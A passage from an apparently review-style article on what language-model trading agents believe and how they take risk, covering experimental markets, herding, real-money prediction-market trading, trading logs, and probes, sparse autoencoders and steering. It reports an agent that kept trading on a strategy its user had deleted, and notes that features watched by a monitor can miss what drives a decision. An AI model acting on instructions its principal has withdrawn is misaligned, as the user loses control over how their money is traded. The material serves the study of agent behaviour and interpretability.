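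The switch also need not reflect a change in Gemini's goal. Gemini may have aimed for accurate forecasts throughout, kept the same belief about the fundamental value, and changed only its beliefs about the others.

Knowing how each model behaves among its own copies was not enough to predict how a mixture would behave. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets, each with the same six models, only two of which had formed bubbles when trading among their own copies. Bubbles appeared in 26 of the 50 markets, and six of those 26 were calm for the first half. The price passed 660, which could not have happened if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60. The study tried only one such mixture, and not every mixture is this unpredictable, since markets with five Qwen agents always produced bubbles.

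### Selling winners and following trends

Ouyang and Sui looked for two habits of human investors in their agents' trades. One is the *disposition effect*, a tendency to sell shares that have gained value since purchase and keep those that have lost value. Agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price. Controlling for the agents' price forecasts reduced the difference to between 2 and 3 points.

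This is weak evidence of a bias. The agents received their first four shares for free, and Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of these at 14, the fundamental value. For an agent that had bought no others, a "gain" meant that the price was above the fundamental value, which is a good reason to sell. Allowing for the agents' forecasts helps, but the forecasts may not capture everything an agent believes. A better test would compare, in the same market and round, two copies of a model that had paid different prices for their shares.

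The other habit is extrapolation. When the price had just risen by 10%, agents' forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were about 4 percentage points higher. Older price changes had less influence. Ouyang and Sui call this an error because the fundamental value never changed. But whether it is an error depends on how accurate the forecasts turn out to be, and a trader surrounded by trend-followers may be right to expect a trend to continue, as Gemini-3-Flash was.

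Agents that forecast higher returns were also more likely to buy. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with earlier research on human investors, whose portfolios respond only weakly to their expectations. However, each agent wrote its forecasts and then its orders in the same reply, so, as Ouyang and Sui acknowledge, the model produced the orders from text that included the forecasts. The model may therefore have been staying consistent with a number it had just written. Asking for the belief and the decision in separate context windows would be a more demanding test.

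### Herding

Traders can also learn from earlier trades. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat an experiment previously run on 32 finance professionals. Participants take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Before trading, each gets a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time. A market maker adjusts the price after every trade.

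In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades. After two purchases, it is 84. A trader with a good signal should then value the asset at 93 and buy, while one with a bad signal should value it at 70 and sell. Traders therefore always do best by following their own signal. The models followed theirs in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

In the second version, the market maker doubts that the traders know anything, so the price moves slowly and is only 58 after two purchases. A trader who knows that nearly all the others are informed should value the asset at 69 even with a bad signal, and so should follow the crowd and buy. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and never herded. Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but in this version herding would have been better in more than a third of the models' decisions, so the 97%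 partly reflects a failure to learn from other traders.

Hansen and Lee report that agents herded when guided to maximize profit. In the second version, herding rose from none to 47% of decisions, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. But the new prompt also told the agents when herding was optimal. In a separate test, telling agents to act as professional traders trained to maximize their firm's profits hardly changed their decisions. Making the payoffs worthless or enormously valuable also had little effect. Without the guidance, the agents seem to have failed to herd more because they didn't calculate the best decision correctly than because they lacked a motive to profit.

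The colors of the signals had a larger effect than money. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, a quarter of all decisions were to buy on bad news or sell on good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this every time. It most likely associated green with rising prices, although its trades would also fit an agent that wanted to lose money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned at length before answering, was unaffected.

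### Written reasons as evidence about trades

Language models can explain each trade as they make it, but the explanations are useful only if they are related to the trades. The best evidence that they are comes from the herding experiment, where a mistake in the written calculations predicts a mistake that appears in the trades. In nearly two thirds of the models' explanations, the agent worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. An agent that reasons this way should sell whenever the price is above 70 and buy whenever it is below 30, whatever its signal. In the first version of the experiment, the models sometimes did trade against the crowd regardless of their signal. One agent bought at 15.52 after a bad signal because it put the value at 30, when the correct figure was about 7.

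Ouyang and Sui used a looser check. Their agents kept notes of plans and lessons and reread them in the next round. An agent was 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next round when the wording of its plan leaned toward buying than when it leaned neither way. The plan may have caused the purchase, since the agent read it before trading, or the agent's reading of the price history may have led to both. A researcher could test which explanation is right by editing the plan before the agent sees it again.

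Another language model, from DeepSeek, then scored the notes from 0 to 1 for each of 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score was 0.21 higher for knowingly riding a bubble and 0.18 higher for following trends. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the agents often knew the share was overpriced and bought it anyway. This is plausible for some agents, but an agent has little reason to write about riding a bubble unless the price is above the fundamental value, so some of the 0.21 difference follows from how Ouyang and Sui defined a bubble.

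### Prompts that change the market

Ouyang and Sui also wrote prompts to encourage or discourage each kind of reasoning and gave them to every agent in a market. The average price was about 17 without these prompts. Encouraging agents to ride a bubble raised it to 22, and discouraging them lowered it to 15.4. Instructions about reasoning can therefore change trades, though some of the discouraging prompts also told agents to prioritize the fundamental value, which is close to telling them what to pay. Fewer than half of the 20 discouraging prompts had a statistically significant effect.

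Encouraging *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, lowered the average price to 14.1, almost exactly the share's fundamental value. Because a bias can produce accurate prices, such prices are poor evidence that the traders are unbiased.

Misleading information can have the opposite effect. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave model traders a signal of an asset's value, along with eight comments saying that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. Every trade moved the price toward the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42% to 68% did when they were misleading, depending on the model. The misleading comments also told the traders to trade on the lower estimate, so the traders may have believed the comments or may have just been following the instruction.

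### Identical copies and memorized experiments

Twenty copies of one model don't provide 20 independent observations, because they share their training and instructions and, in a market, see the same prices. Ouyang and Sui observed more than 60,000 individual decisions, but their main tests of the disposition effect and extrapolation allowed only for correlation among each agent's own decisions. This probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

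Using different models reduces the variation in trades less than one might expect. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to mispricing. The remainder was more strongly correlated between more capable models, but not significantly more so between models from the same company. They estimate that averaging over any number of such models would reduce the variation in this remainder by only about half, the same reduction as averaging two independent traders.

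The models' training data may also include accounts of these experiments. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers on the 1988 trading design alone. Saxena and colleagues asked each model to identify the forecasting experiment from its instructions alone. The models o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash identified it and its main result, though none could state how high the bubbles had been. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the pricing equation while forecasting, although nobody had given it the equation.

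o3 and Gemini-3-Flash both recognized the experiment, but only o3 formed bubbles as the human participants had. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing it, yet its bubbles were among the most human-like. Memory of the experiment therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but it makes some forecasts harder to interpret. Gemini-3-Flash might forecast 60 because it divided 3 by 0.05 or because it remembered the answer. Changing the dividend and disguising the setting would help distinguish these explanations. Real markets largely avoid this problem because future prices aren't in the training data.

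## Records of models trading with real money

When models trade on a real exchange, using real money that belongs to someone else, no experimenter controls the market. Prices move for reasons that may not be in the record, and each model decides what to look up and when to trade.

### Six models on Kalshi

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 10,000 dollars each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. For 57 days from January 12, 2026, each model could trade every 15 to 45 minutes, search the web and keep notes. All six lost money. For the last four weeks, the models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they had to find markets themselves instead of choosing from a fixed list.

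| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Settled Kalshi positions that made money | Return on Kalshi | Trades on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 31% | −16.0% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | 52% | −20.0% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48% | −20.5% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41% | −25.9% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 29% | −30.5% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15% | −30.8% | 0 |

The models had different trading styles. GPT-5.2 kept its bets small and never lost more than $124 on a contract it held until the outcome was known. Grok 4.20 lost $928 on one such contract. GLM-4.7's largest win on such a contract was $18 and its largest loss was $368. Zhang and colleagues think this is because it sold winning positions quickly and sometimes kept losing ones.

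These styles are hard to interpret as attitudes to risk. GPT-5.2 may have been cautious, or its beliefs may have been close to the market's. The prompt also advised on bet size, and orders often failed because nobody would take the other side. The styles also didn't carry over well between exchanges. Grok 4.1 Fast looks reckless on Kalshi, where it made a few large bets and lost most of them, but it never traded on Polymarket.

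The trading system also blocked any position that cost more than 15% of the account. Such a limit can hide an agent's beliefs. If a contract costs 60 cents, an agent with logarithmic utility should stake 15% of its money if it thinks the event is 66% likely, and 75% if it thinks the event is 90% likely. Under the limit, it would stake 15% in both cases. No loss on a settled contract was large enough for the position to have reached the limit, so the limit may not have mattered much here.

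Zhang and colleagues suggested in the prompt that models estimate the true probability of an outcome before betting on it, and they kept the full transcripts of the models' reasoning. But they left comparing those probabilities with prices for later work. They treat the share of settled positions that made money as a measure of accuracy, which is misleading without the purchase prices, because a contract bought for 20 cents only has to pay out slightly more than 20% of the time to be profitable. GLM-4.7, for example, won less often than three of the other models but lost the least money. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

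### Why profit is a poor measure of belief

Suppose a model makes 20 bets of 100 dollars at even odds on unrelated events, and each bet has a 55% chance of winning. The model will lose money overall 25% of the time, and a model whose bets each have a 45% chance of winning will make money 25% of the time. Even after 100 bets, both figures are about 13%.

Real bets are often related, which makes luck more important. Grok 4.20 made 10.9% in a 23-day run before the study began, and it was up 15.5% on February 6. Someone who stopped watching then would have thought it a skilled trader. On February 11, its account fell by 9% in a little over five hours when several related positions settled against it.

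A model can make money on average even if its forecasts are worse than the market's. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an event is 60% likely, the market price is 50 cents and a forecaster believes the probability is 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 percentage points and the market by 10, but each contract the forecaster buys earns 10 cents on average. A buyer who believed the probability was 51% would earn the same amount per contract.

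Gu and colleagues prove a general formula for agents that bet in proportion to how far they disagree with the price:

expected profit = accuracy advantage over the price + disagreement with the price − trading costs.

In the example, if we measure accuracy with a quadratic score, the accuracy advantage is −0.16 and the disagreement is 0.32, so the expected profit before costs is 0.16. One version of GPT-5.5 also made a profit even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market's. Its lower accuracy reduced its return by 15.4 percentage points, but its disagreement with the market added 32.2 points, for a return of 16.8%.

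Profit is even weaker evidence of an agent's attitude to risk. The bold and cautious agents that all staked 40 dollars on an interest-rate cut would all have won or lost the same amount. Once we know what an agent bet and at what price, the result is mostly evidence about the event.

### Holding the forecasts fixed

To separate the forecast from the size of the bet, Gu and colleagues calculated what various betting rules would have earned from the same 94,453 forecasts, which 18 models had made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They used the recorded prices and assumed that the bets would not have moved them. The table shows the returns for three of the most accurate models.

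| How the rule sets the stakes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to disagreement with the price | 39% | 29% | 27% |
| In proportion to the disagreement relative to the odds | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| Only on the largest disagreement in each group of markets | 9% | −19% | −13% |
| Less on larger disagreements | 0% | −5% | −2% |
| To maximize expected logarithmic utility | −100% | −100% | 1,247% |

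Each column uses the same forecasts, so the differences within it come entirely from the rules. The last rule, the Kelly criterion, treats each forecast as exactly right and stakes a lot when the forecast is far from the price, so it can lose everything if the forecasts are slightly wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's enormous gain under this rule is so uncertain that we can learn almost nothing from it.

A researcher could also apply the same idea in reverse, using a model's forecasts and actual stakes to find the rule that best reproduces the stakes, and so learn how the model turns beliefs into bets. This works only if the model's stated forecasts are the beliefs it bets on. That is doubtful for the GPT models that Pal and colleagues tested, because those models bet against their own forecasts more than half the time.

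Inferring a model's attitude to risk from a stake also requires the model to have chosen the stake. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system in which a language model supplies the probability and ordinary code does the rest. In one case, the model put the chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month at 82%. The contract cost 34.6 cents, and the system suggested staking 18.1% of the account. If the model had chosen this stake, it would imply a constant relative risk aversion coefficient, g, of about 4.4, which is quite cautious. But the code sets the stake at a quarter of the Kelly stake, whatever the model's attitude to risk.

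### Settings that look like preferences

Users' settings can have a similar effect even when the model places the orders itself. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two fleets of agents on platforms they run. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) for 21 days, all using the same Qwen model. In the second, which began in June 2026, users created between 500 and 599 agents to trade futures, mostly with 10,000 dollars of simulated money at live prices. In both fleets, users could write a strategy and set five sliders, including one for risk.

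In the second fleet, each step up on the five-point risk slider raised an agent's *leverage*, the size of a position relative to the collateral behind it, by 0.425 on average. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely (the rank correlation was 0.84). The screen layout also affected trading. The screen listed the three assets that had risen most, and agents bought or sold the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. An observer might mistake some of this effect for a preference for assets that have risen a lot.

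The fleets also handled conflicting instructions differently. In the first, agents with the trading-activity slider at its lowest setting traded rarely, even when their written strategy called for trading. In the second, agents often followed the written strategy instead.

Barton and colleagues conclude that this surrounding system determines behavior more than the model's reasoning does. Their evidence shows that settings matter a lot, but it can't show that models matter less, because the models hardly varied. The first fleet used only one model, and on one day in July, 86 of the second fleet's 91 active agents used another. The fleets do show that agents running on the same model can look bold or cautious depending on their users. To attribute a preference to the model, a researcher would have to find a tendency that persists when the settings change and differs from what other models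 do with the same settings.

Agents in the second fleet generally didn't take smaller positions in more volatile assets, and this pattern doesn't look like an attitude to risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how volatile the asset's price had been. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group were 5.7 times as volatile as in the least volatile. If expected returns are the same, an investor with constant relative risk aversion should take a position about 32 times smaller in the most volatile group, because the best position is inversely proportional to the square of volatility. But the agents' median position rose from $3,500 to $5,000. No single level of risk aversion would explain this unless the agents expected far higher returns in volatile markets, so they were more likely using a default size. In 45% of cases,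 agents noted how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position, but they chose the same sizes as agents that didn't.

Alpha Arena, a competition run by the company Nof1 in late 2025, compared models using the same prompt. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that Qwen3-Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on prices falling. These differences persisted across trial runs even though the models' profit rankings changed. Nof1 gives few figures, however. The prompt told models to bet more when they were more confident, and Qwen reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Qwen's large positions may therefore reflect how it reports confidence rather than a higher tolerance for risk.

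Choices are also quicker to measure than profits. Barton and colleagues ran agents with identical instructions on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair, one agent lost $88 while the other gained $21. They recommend comparing what agents chose with what was available. This comparison can reveal a pattern within a day, while profits take weeks.

### What a trading log would need

To support inference about beliefs, a log would have to contain the model's probability for each event, including events it decided not to bet on. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell whether the model passed up a bet because it agreed with the price or because it was cautious. Ideally, the model would give this probability in a separate context window, before it sees the price. A second decision can provide separate evidence about risk attitude. For example, the agents in Maresca's experiment divided their remaining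 cash between a risky and a safe asset after trading ended.

The log should also record every price at which the model could have traded, how many contracts were on offer, and the fees. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) saves the full list of outstanding buy and sell orders over time, along with everything the agent reads and does. A researcher can then replay the market and put the agent back in the same situation, perhaps with a different price.

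A single trade may be close to random, so repeated decisions are important. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 situations three times each and required the models to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. One trade by either Qwen model is therefore weak evidence of what it prefers. With enough repetitions, a researcher could estimate how often the model makes each choice and whether those frequencies change with prices.

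Finally, the log should include the full prompt for every decision, including the user's settings, the agent's saved notes and any software limits on its orders. For example, the published prompt in Arora and Malpani's study includes instructions to be conservative and to keep each position below 20% of the agent's money, so caution in its trades may come from those instructions. Saved notes can affect trades long after the instructions have changed. One agent in the second fleet made 31 of its 32 trades under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Someone who looked only at the agent's current settings could easily have mistaken the old strategy for the model's own preference.

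## Reading beliefs and risk attitudes from a model's internals

A trading log can record everything an agent read and did, but not the computation in between. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record this computation, which might settle questions that the agent's choices leave open. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, this meant reading code with named variables, but researchers have to work out what a language model's unnamed internal variables represent.

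### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, which its layers read and update in turn. The numbers at a particular layer and token are the model's *activations* there.

A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. To build one for a model's beliefs, a researcher could run the model on many questions, label each question with a probability, and find the weights that best predict the labels. The weights also define a *direction*, a pattern of changes to the activations that raises the probe's estimate.

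A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because it contributes to many concepts at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, from which it can approximately rebuild the originals. Ideally, each entry in the longer list, called a *feature*, corresponds to one concept. Training takes no labels, but someone then has to work out what the features mean. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) matched 7,278 of 131,072 features to 46 economic topics, such as leverage and risk aversion, by checking which texts activated each feature.

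Probes built on readable features aren't necessarily better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared these probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a front page. Adding sparse autoencoders to the ordinary methods did not consistently improve results, even when data were scarce or mislabeled. Sparse autoencoders may be better suited to changing a model's behavior, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found them much more effective for that purpose than earlier work had reported.

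*Steering* means altering activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction. The direction can come from a probe, a feature, or the average difference between two sets of activations, such as those before large bets and those before small ones. Researchers compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

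### Information a model has but does not use

An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two activations always equal the model's probability of an interest-rate cut, and later layers use only one of them to set the stake. A probe that reads the other would predict the stake perfectly, but changing that activation would not change the stake.

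In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a legal settlement, into the filings of twelve US companies and asked language models for investment judgments. For comparison, they put a neutral paragraph in the same place. They also varied the amount of unrelated text. In their main open-weight model, they measured sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as default and litigation.

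| Length of filing | Effect of the paragraph on the probability of "sell" | Risk features where the model read the paragraph | Risk features at the point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | +3.2 percentage points | About 60 times as active as with neutral text | No difference |
| 128,000 tokens | +0.4 points, within the noise | About 30 times as active as with neutral text | No difference |

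Someone monitoring the features would have concluded that the risk affected both decisions if they looked at the paragraph, or neither if they looked at the point of decision. Each conclusion would have been wrong about one of the two lengths. Asking the model about the risk wouldn't have helped, because it could still recall the facts correctly for all twelve companies at the greatest length.

Liu and Liu then investigated how the paragraph affected the short-filing decisions. Their model keeps a fixed-size running summary of what it has read and a record of each token that it can look up later. Replacing the summary with one from a neutral filing removed about two thirds of the paragraph's influence, although the model could still look up the paragraph. Putting the summary from a risky filing into a neutral one created 44% of the influence, although there was no risky paragraph to look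 up. Blocking all lookup of the paragraph removed 44% to 48% of the influence.

These estimates are rough. Swapping summaries between two neutral filings should have changed nothing, but it moved the result by more than a third as much as the real swap, though in no consistent direction. Liu and Liu also measured only certain words and features at the point of decision, so they may have missed the risk if it was there in another form. Still, finding no trace of a belief just before a bet doesn't show that the belief played no part in the bet.

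### What a gambling model's activations reveal

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, looked for traces of risk-taking in models as they gambled. In the main game, a slot machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so every bet lost 10% on average. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. In an investment game, models chose among a safe exit and three gambles that lost money on average. In a third game, they spun a wheel with unknown odds.

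Three measures describe how the models bet:

- *Betting aggression* is the average share of its balance that the model stakes.
- *Loss chasing* is the average proportional rise in that share after a loss, with any fall counted as zero.
- *Extreme betting* is the share of rounds in which the model stakes at least half its balance.

Measured loss chasing can rise even when the bet stays the same, because a loss shrinks the balance. A model that bets $10 of its $100, loses, and bets another $10 has gone from betting 10% of its balance to 11%. A probe might therefore seem to detect loss chasing when it has only detected the smaller balance. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues removed the part of each measure that the balance and round number could predict. They then tried to predict the rest from 200 sparse-autoencoder features, recorded just before each decision, and tested the predictions on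 games they had not used for fitting. The table shows the share of the remaining variation that the features explained. A negative number means that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

| Model and game | Betting aggression | Loss chasing | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, slot machine | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, investment | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, wheel | 7% | 11% | −2% |
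| Llama 3.1 8B, slot machine | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, investment | 27% | 2% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wheel | 7% | 15% | 3% |

Most of these effects are real but small to medium, and most of the variation in betting remains unexplained. The formulas also didn't carry over between games. On Gemma, a formula fitted to the slot machine did worse than guessing when applied to the wheel, where it tended to score risky play as safe. This is evidence that no single internal quantity represents the model's attitude to risk, at least among the features Lee and colleagues used.

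They also tested whether changing the activations would change the bets. They averaged a model's activations over the rounds in which it bet most boldly for its balance and round number, then subtracted the average over its most cautious rounds to get a direction. Adding this direction made both models stake more. Removing it lowered the average stake by 3.7% of the balance for Gemma and 5.2% for Llama, which suggests that the models were relying on something along that direction. Adding a direction is weaker evidence of this, because it can produce behavior by a route the model doesn't normally use.

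Lee and colleagues found that steering along the direction their readout relied on changed bets no more than steering along random directions did. They conclude that reading risk and setting the stake use different directions. This may be too strong, because the readout came from layer 22, while they steered in earlier layers, chosen because steering there moved the bets most. A readout built from those layers might have done better. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a successful readout has found the cause of a choice.

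Even the direction that worked doesn't show why a model bets. It came from the difference between bold and cautious bets, so it could represent optimism about the next spin, a liking for risk or a wish to win back losses.

### Steering a model's attitude to risk

The same ambiguity affects a direction that Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built from lotteries in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*. They had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars. After each choice, they paired the gamble it picked with a new random one. If the model picks one gamble over another three times out of four, this process should spend three times as long on the first, so the time spent on each gamble measures how much the model prefers it.

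Zhu and colleagues then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and found the weights on those activations that best predicted the preferences inferred from its choices. They used these weights as a steering direction and tested it on new decisions, such as a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding the direction moved choices toward the risky option, and subtracting it moved them toward the safe one. A direction built from lists of words about danger and safety had little effect, so measuring the model's choices evidently produced a better steering direction.

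It is less clear that the direction represents an attitude to risk. Any agent that likes money prefers a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, however cautious it is, so a direction that predicts which gambles a model prefers may mostly represent how good the model judges a gamble to be. Steering also changed how dangerous the model judged 150 real activities to be, and it sometimes made the model describe them more mildly. A model that sees less danger will take more risks even if its tolerance for danger stays the same, so beliefs and risk attitudes are hard to separate in a model's internals too.

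Chen, Didisheim and colleagues came closer to separating them. They offered Gemma 2 9B a choice between a stock fund and US Treasuries, and increased a feature they had matched to risk aversion. The probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly, whereas telling the model to be 10% or 20% more risk averse made it jump suddenly. They then offered two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. When they increased the feature, the model always picked the $12 million project, as a cautious investor should, but strong enough instructions to be risk averse made it pick the $7 million one.

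This is useful evidence that the feature didn't simply damage the model's judgment or make it avoid money. But a public database labels the feature "avoidance and caution in various contexts", which could include a belief that stocks will fall. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues also report that the instructions changed many unrelated features, with the largest side effect about half the size of the change in risk aversion. That comparison inherently favors feature steering, because adding one feature's direction changes little else at the layer where it is added.

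Steering one trait can appear to change another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, built steering directions from pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable". In a game where a model divides money between itself and someone else, the fairness direction moved several models between splitting the money equally and keeping it all. In a job-search game, the researchers estimated a model's patience from the lowest wage it would accept. A direction for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's estimated patience over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

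The effect of steering on Phi 4 may reflect a change in its attitude to risk rather than greater patience. Each round of the game had some chance of being the last, so waiting for a better wage was also a gamble. The patience estimate assumed that the model was risk neutral, so a change in its attitude to risk alone would have moved the estimate.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's confidence in its answer is easier to study than its attitude to risk, because researchers know which answers are right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. The experiment had four phases:

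1. Models answered 1,000 four-option questions. The researchers measured confidence from the probability of the chosen answer, and in a separate prompt asked the model how sure it was.
2. Models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered one model's activations while it decided whether to abstain.
4. The prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%.

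GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions in the second phase. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these decisions far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention after controlling for the answer probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Activations just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure, so both measures seem to capture only part of that information.

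In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, all of which it had answered correctly. When they steered the model along the resulting direction, its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other.

This causal effect is large, but the direction may reflect some reluctance to answer as well as doubt about the answer. The researchers sorted questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The two groups differed mainly in confidence (64% and 29%), but they also differed in the probability of abstaining (12% and 27%). A further analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to a change in the model's threshold. But it measured the change in confidence by how much steering shifted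 the same difference between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever that difference was negative. A shift in the difference is therefore closely tied to abstention by construction and doesn't separate doubt about the answer from reluctance to answer.

The accuracy figures also leave some doubt. Steering raised the share of questions answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy fell only from 59% to 54%, which implies that the extra answers were right about half the time. If the model had been abstaining mainly on questions it didn't know, we would expect the extra answers to be much less accurate. A direction built from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would give a cleaner test.

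In the fourth phase, models changed how often they abstained when the threshold changed. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding of Wang, Zhou and colleagues that models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty for a mistake. One explanation is that models can compare their confidence with a threshold they are given, but don't work out the threshold from the payoffs. Abstention also depended on the wording of the prompt. Gemma rarely abstained under the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

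### When the labels come from choices

Reading preferences from a model's internals has an added difficulty, because there is no answer key for what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes, and argued that models have internal structures through which they rank those outcomes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for such a structure in two open-weight models (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026). They had the models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

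These correlations are impressive, but they are weak evidence of an inner preference because the researchers trained the probe to predict choices in the first place. As *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out, a model may represent that a task is a math problem and also happen to choose math problems. The probe could then predict its choices from the subject alone. If the probe instead tracks how the model values a task, its output should change when the context changes what the model values.

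Gilg and colleagues checked this by giving Gemma an evil persona. The probe normally scored harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones, but under the persona it scored them 1.2 points above. They also trained a comparison probe on representations of the same conversations from a separate model that only encodes text. Under the persona, this probe's scores for harmful tasks also rose, but stayed below its scores for harmless ones. Gemma's activations therefore seem to contain more information about the persona's preferences than the text encoder's representations do.

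They also added the direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. The probability that Gemma picked the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign. Random directions had no effect. As in the gambling study, the best layer for prediction (32) came after the best layer for steering (23).

It is unclear what the direction represents, because it also separates true statements from false ones. The model may prefer saying true things, in which case the separation reflects one more preference. Or the direction may represent something broader, such as how appropriate a response is. An observer who used it to measure utility could then mistake a change in the model's beliefs for a change in its preferences.

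Because of this circularity, a probe trained on beliefs inferred from bets can't resolve what the bets leave ambiguous. As the 40-dollar stake showed, one bet can fit many beliefs, depending on the utility function. Suppose a researcher assumes logarithmic utility, calculates a belief from each of a model's stakes, and trains a probe to predict those beliefs. High accuracy wouldn't support the assumption, because another utility function would produce different labels in the same order, and a second probe would probably predict those about as well.

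A readout also has the same limits as the choices it was trained on. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* found that the preferences it measured had no significant effect on how well models did agentic tasks, which involve acting over several steps. A readout trained on such preferences might be accurate but still be a poor guide to how hard an agent will work for a client.

### What would count as a belief

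Researchers can avoid the circularity by training a probe on facts instead of choices, for example on statements they know to be true or false. But the probe may then learn what is true, or what people commonly say, rather than what the model believes. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein therefore ask for more than successful prediction. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief:

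- *Accuracy*: it should usually be right about subjects the model knows.
- *Coherence*: its values for related claims should fit together, so that an event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to one.
- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across subjects.
- *Use*: the model should act on it.

The confidence study has the strongest evidence of accuracy and use, though it is unclear what its steering changed. It used one kind of factual question, so it doesn't establish uniformity. It also didn't test coherence, though this would be easy to do by applying a readout to the logically related questions that Paleka and colleagues used. The gambling readout measures behavior rather than belief, but it would do badly on similar standards because it didn't transfer between games and steering along it didn't change the bets.

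Coherence is a demanding standard for a model whose stated probabilities are often inconsistent. If its internal values were inconsistent too, the readout might be poor, or the model might have no single belief to find. But if changing the internal value for an event reliably changes the model's bets on that event, there is some reason to call the value a belief, even when it isn't perfectly consistent with the others.

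### Compared with inference from choices

| | Inference from choices | Probes and features | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
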